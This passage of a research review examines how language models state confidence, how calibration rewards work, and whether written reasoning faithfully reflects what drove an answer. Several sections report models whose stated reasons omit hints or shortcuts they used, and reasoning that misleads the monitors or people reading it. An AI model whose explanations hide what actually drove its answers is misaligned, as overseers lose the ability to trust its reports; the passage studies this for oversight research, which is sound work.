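The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Steps that argue for one answer could raise the model's confidence in it whether or not it is right, while a search for alternatives could reveal what the first attempt missed. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

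### Training models to give calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence makes no difference. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence.

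If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If the penalty is the log loss, an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would have an incentive to give wrong answers.

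The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a clear improvement but still a large error.

The trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence. Without this analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis more than doubled the length of its responses but reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement came from the reward, though the analysis helped too.

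*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence before reasoning and another after. The first estimates the chance that the model can solve the question, and the second estimates the chance that its particular answer is correct. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of a seven-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best single-confidence method.

These rewards don't depend on whether the reason is faithful. In the medical example, a model that follows the colleague and states 80% confidence earns 0.64 on average, whether its written reason mentions the colleague or only the symptoms. Stating 99% would earn 0.60. Training can therefore correct the confidence without getting the model to mention the colleague.

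*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens inside the model as well. Its reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This is algebraically the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training greatly reduced confident mistakes, but seemed to affect mainly a late stage of the computation, where the model converts an existing internal signal into a stated confidence. The underlying reasoning stayed much the same.

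Improved confidence may also be a poor guide to whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, to predict whether they would succeed. Training made their confidence better at separating tasks they could complete from tasks they couldn't, but not at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. A confidence of 80% might then reflect only the kind of task, while the written reason is about the particular attempt.

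Training can target faithfulness directly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on questions that contained hints. A monitor that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 after training, up from 0.47, although this comes from a single training run. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, can increase the reward while the reasoning still under-reports the use of shortcuts.

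### How a model produces its stated confidence

If a model derived its confidence from its written reason, an accurate confidence might be some evidence for the reason. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated where the stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a question and its earlier answer, and asked how confident it was.

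The researchers found evidence that the model works out its confidence before it reaches the point where it must give a rating, rather than only when someone asks for it. Information about confidence appears at the first position after the answer, and later layers of the network carry it to the position where the model writes its rating.

The most convincing test swapped the model's internal activity at that position between questions. Inserting activity from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so disturbing the network could not alone explain the change. The stored information also predicted the stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's words did, which suggests that the stated confidence reflects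 more than those probabilities.

In the main experiments, the researchers told the model not to write any reasoning, and it still produced reasonably calibrated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.12. A model can therefore give a useful confidence without writing a reason. When it gives both, they may come from partly separate computations.

Smaller models may have an internal signal of whether their answers are right that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity can separate right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8.

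### Measuring both in the same model

The most direct comparison is in an appendix to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no predictions about matters such as heart disease and income, explain each prediction, and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Five other language models then predicted what the first model would answer in a similar case, with and without its explanation. This is a form of simulatability, and the researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

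(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

This share ranged from 11% to 37% across individual models. The table groups the results of all 18 models by stated confidence, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Stated confidence | Model's answers correct | Predictors right without explanation | Predictors right with explanation | Errors removed |
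|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
| Medium | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| Low | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

Models gave more helpful explanations when they stated higher confidence, but their answers were no more likely to be correct. This pattern held for every Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 model when comparing high with medium confidence, but not consistently for the smaller open models.

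However, the difference between high and medium confidence is small. With an explanation, the predictors were almost equally accurate in both groups. The gain was larger in the high-confidence group mainly because the predictors had done slightly worse there without an explanation. The models gave low confidence only about 2% of the time. High, medium and low aren't probabilities, so the study can't measure calibration error. And because the predictors were language models, some of their success may have come from something other than the explanations.

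Explanations could also mislead. In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the model's explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Jeripity Venkata's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined the confidence and reasoning of eight models shown documents that contradicted known facts. Sometimes a model accepted a document under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Its reasoning in the two cases was still almost as similar in meaning (a score of 0.784) as reasoning that led to the same answer (0.817). Stated confidence was slightly higher when the model already knew the fact. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people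 monitoring a model should read its expressions of confidence rather than its arguments.

That advice goes further than the results support. For little-known facts, knowing the answer beforehand accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence. The study also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. These phrases were the most likely to show why the model had accepted or rejected the document, so removing them was bound to make the texts look more alike.

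In a third study, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use a language model to map which written steps logically support the answer. They then measure how much the answer also depends on the other steps, and count that extra dependence as unfaithful. Across five models, answers with more unfaithful dependence were also more uncertain, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. But unfaithfulness had no consistent connection with whether the answer was correct.

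The link with uncertainty may partly follow from how the measure works. If the supporting steps already make an answer nearly certain, the other steps can add little, so uncertainty and extra dependence will both be low. Uncertainty also differs from calibration error, since a model can be uncertain about exactly the answers it should be uncertain about.

None of the three studies tests whether better calibration makes a model's stated reasons more faithful. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on questions with hints of known reliability, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for calibration as well. They could then compare how often each copy disclosed a hint that had changed its answer. Neither reward depends on disclosing hints, so the rewards themselves give no reason to expect a difference, but training might have side effects.

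### Estimating confidence from explanations

Explanations can also help estimate whether an answer is correct. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) computed attributions for a language model's predictions and trained a small classifier on these and other features to predict whether the model was right. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) used attributions to lower a model's confidence when no words strongly supported any class.

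When an explanation improves a confidence score that was already calibrated, the original score must have lacked some information. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to 100 answers and 70 are correct. A checker finds that half of the answers have explanations containing a claim that the source material doesn't support. Of these answers, 50% are correct, compared with 90% of the rest. Replacing 0.7 with 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second removes a grouping loss of 0.04. If the original score was badly calibrated, the improvement might come only from rescaling it, so a fair comparison would recalibrate the original first.

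An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help identify wrong answers, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights. An unsupported claim in the explanation can be a sign of a wrong answer even if the claim played no part in producing that answer.

More recent methods measure how stable explanations are. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, sample several explanations, give more weight to those that fit the question logically, and combine the answers they lead to. Damani and colleagues keep the answer fixed, sample several analyses of its uncertainty, and average the resulting confidences. Averaging helped only modestly because the analyses mostly led to similar confidences.

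Stability would overstate the model's accuracy in the medical example. The model follows the colleague every time, so all its samples agree and all its explanations support the same option. A score based on agreement would be close to 100%, although only 80% of the answers are correct.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations from models that answer questions about pictures. The first score, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that another model confirms. It measures agreement with the picture, not with the answering model's computation, so it isn't faithfulness in the sense used here. The second, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers.

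In one example, a model wrongly answered "noon" when asked what time of day a photo showed. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. A separate model gave a probability of 0.98 that the explanation supported "noon", but also 0.72 that it supported "afternoon". Dividing 0.98 by the total for all the options gives a contrastiveness of only 0.57.

Across three models and three sets of questions, the average of the two scores estimated correctness with an ECE of 0.197, compared with 0.275 for the best of three earlier measures of explanation quality.

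### How people read confidence and reasons

People tend to treat a written reason as evidence that an answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between what users believed and how reliable the answers were, and helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

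He and colleagues tested their scores on people who, like blind users of such a system, couldn't see the pictures. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then judged whether the answer was correct. On one set of questions, adding the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude responses where participants said they were unsure.

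The researchers then showed people several different scores, each labeled as the AI's confidence that its explanation was accurate. People judged answers more accurately when the score was better calibrated, and calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in their accuracy. This is more direct evidence that calibration matters than most experiments with classifiers provide. But the 60% figure is rough, because the comparison involved only the two scores and combinations of them, and these also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

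People used the same number in similar ways whether it was labelled visual fidelity, contrastiveness or confidence. They seem to have read a score for the explanation as the chance that the answer was correct. A high score could therefore increase trust in an answer even if no one had checked whether the explanation described how the model reached the answer.
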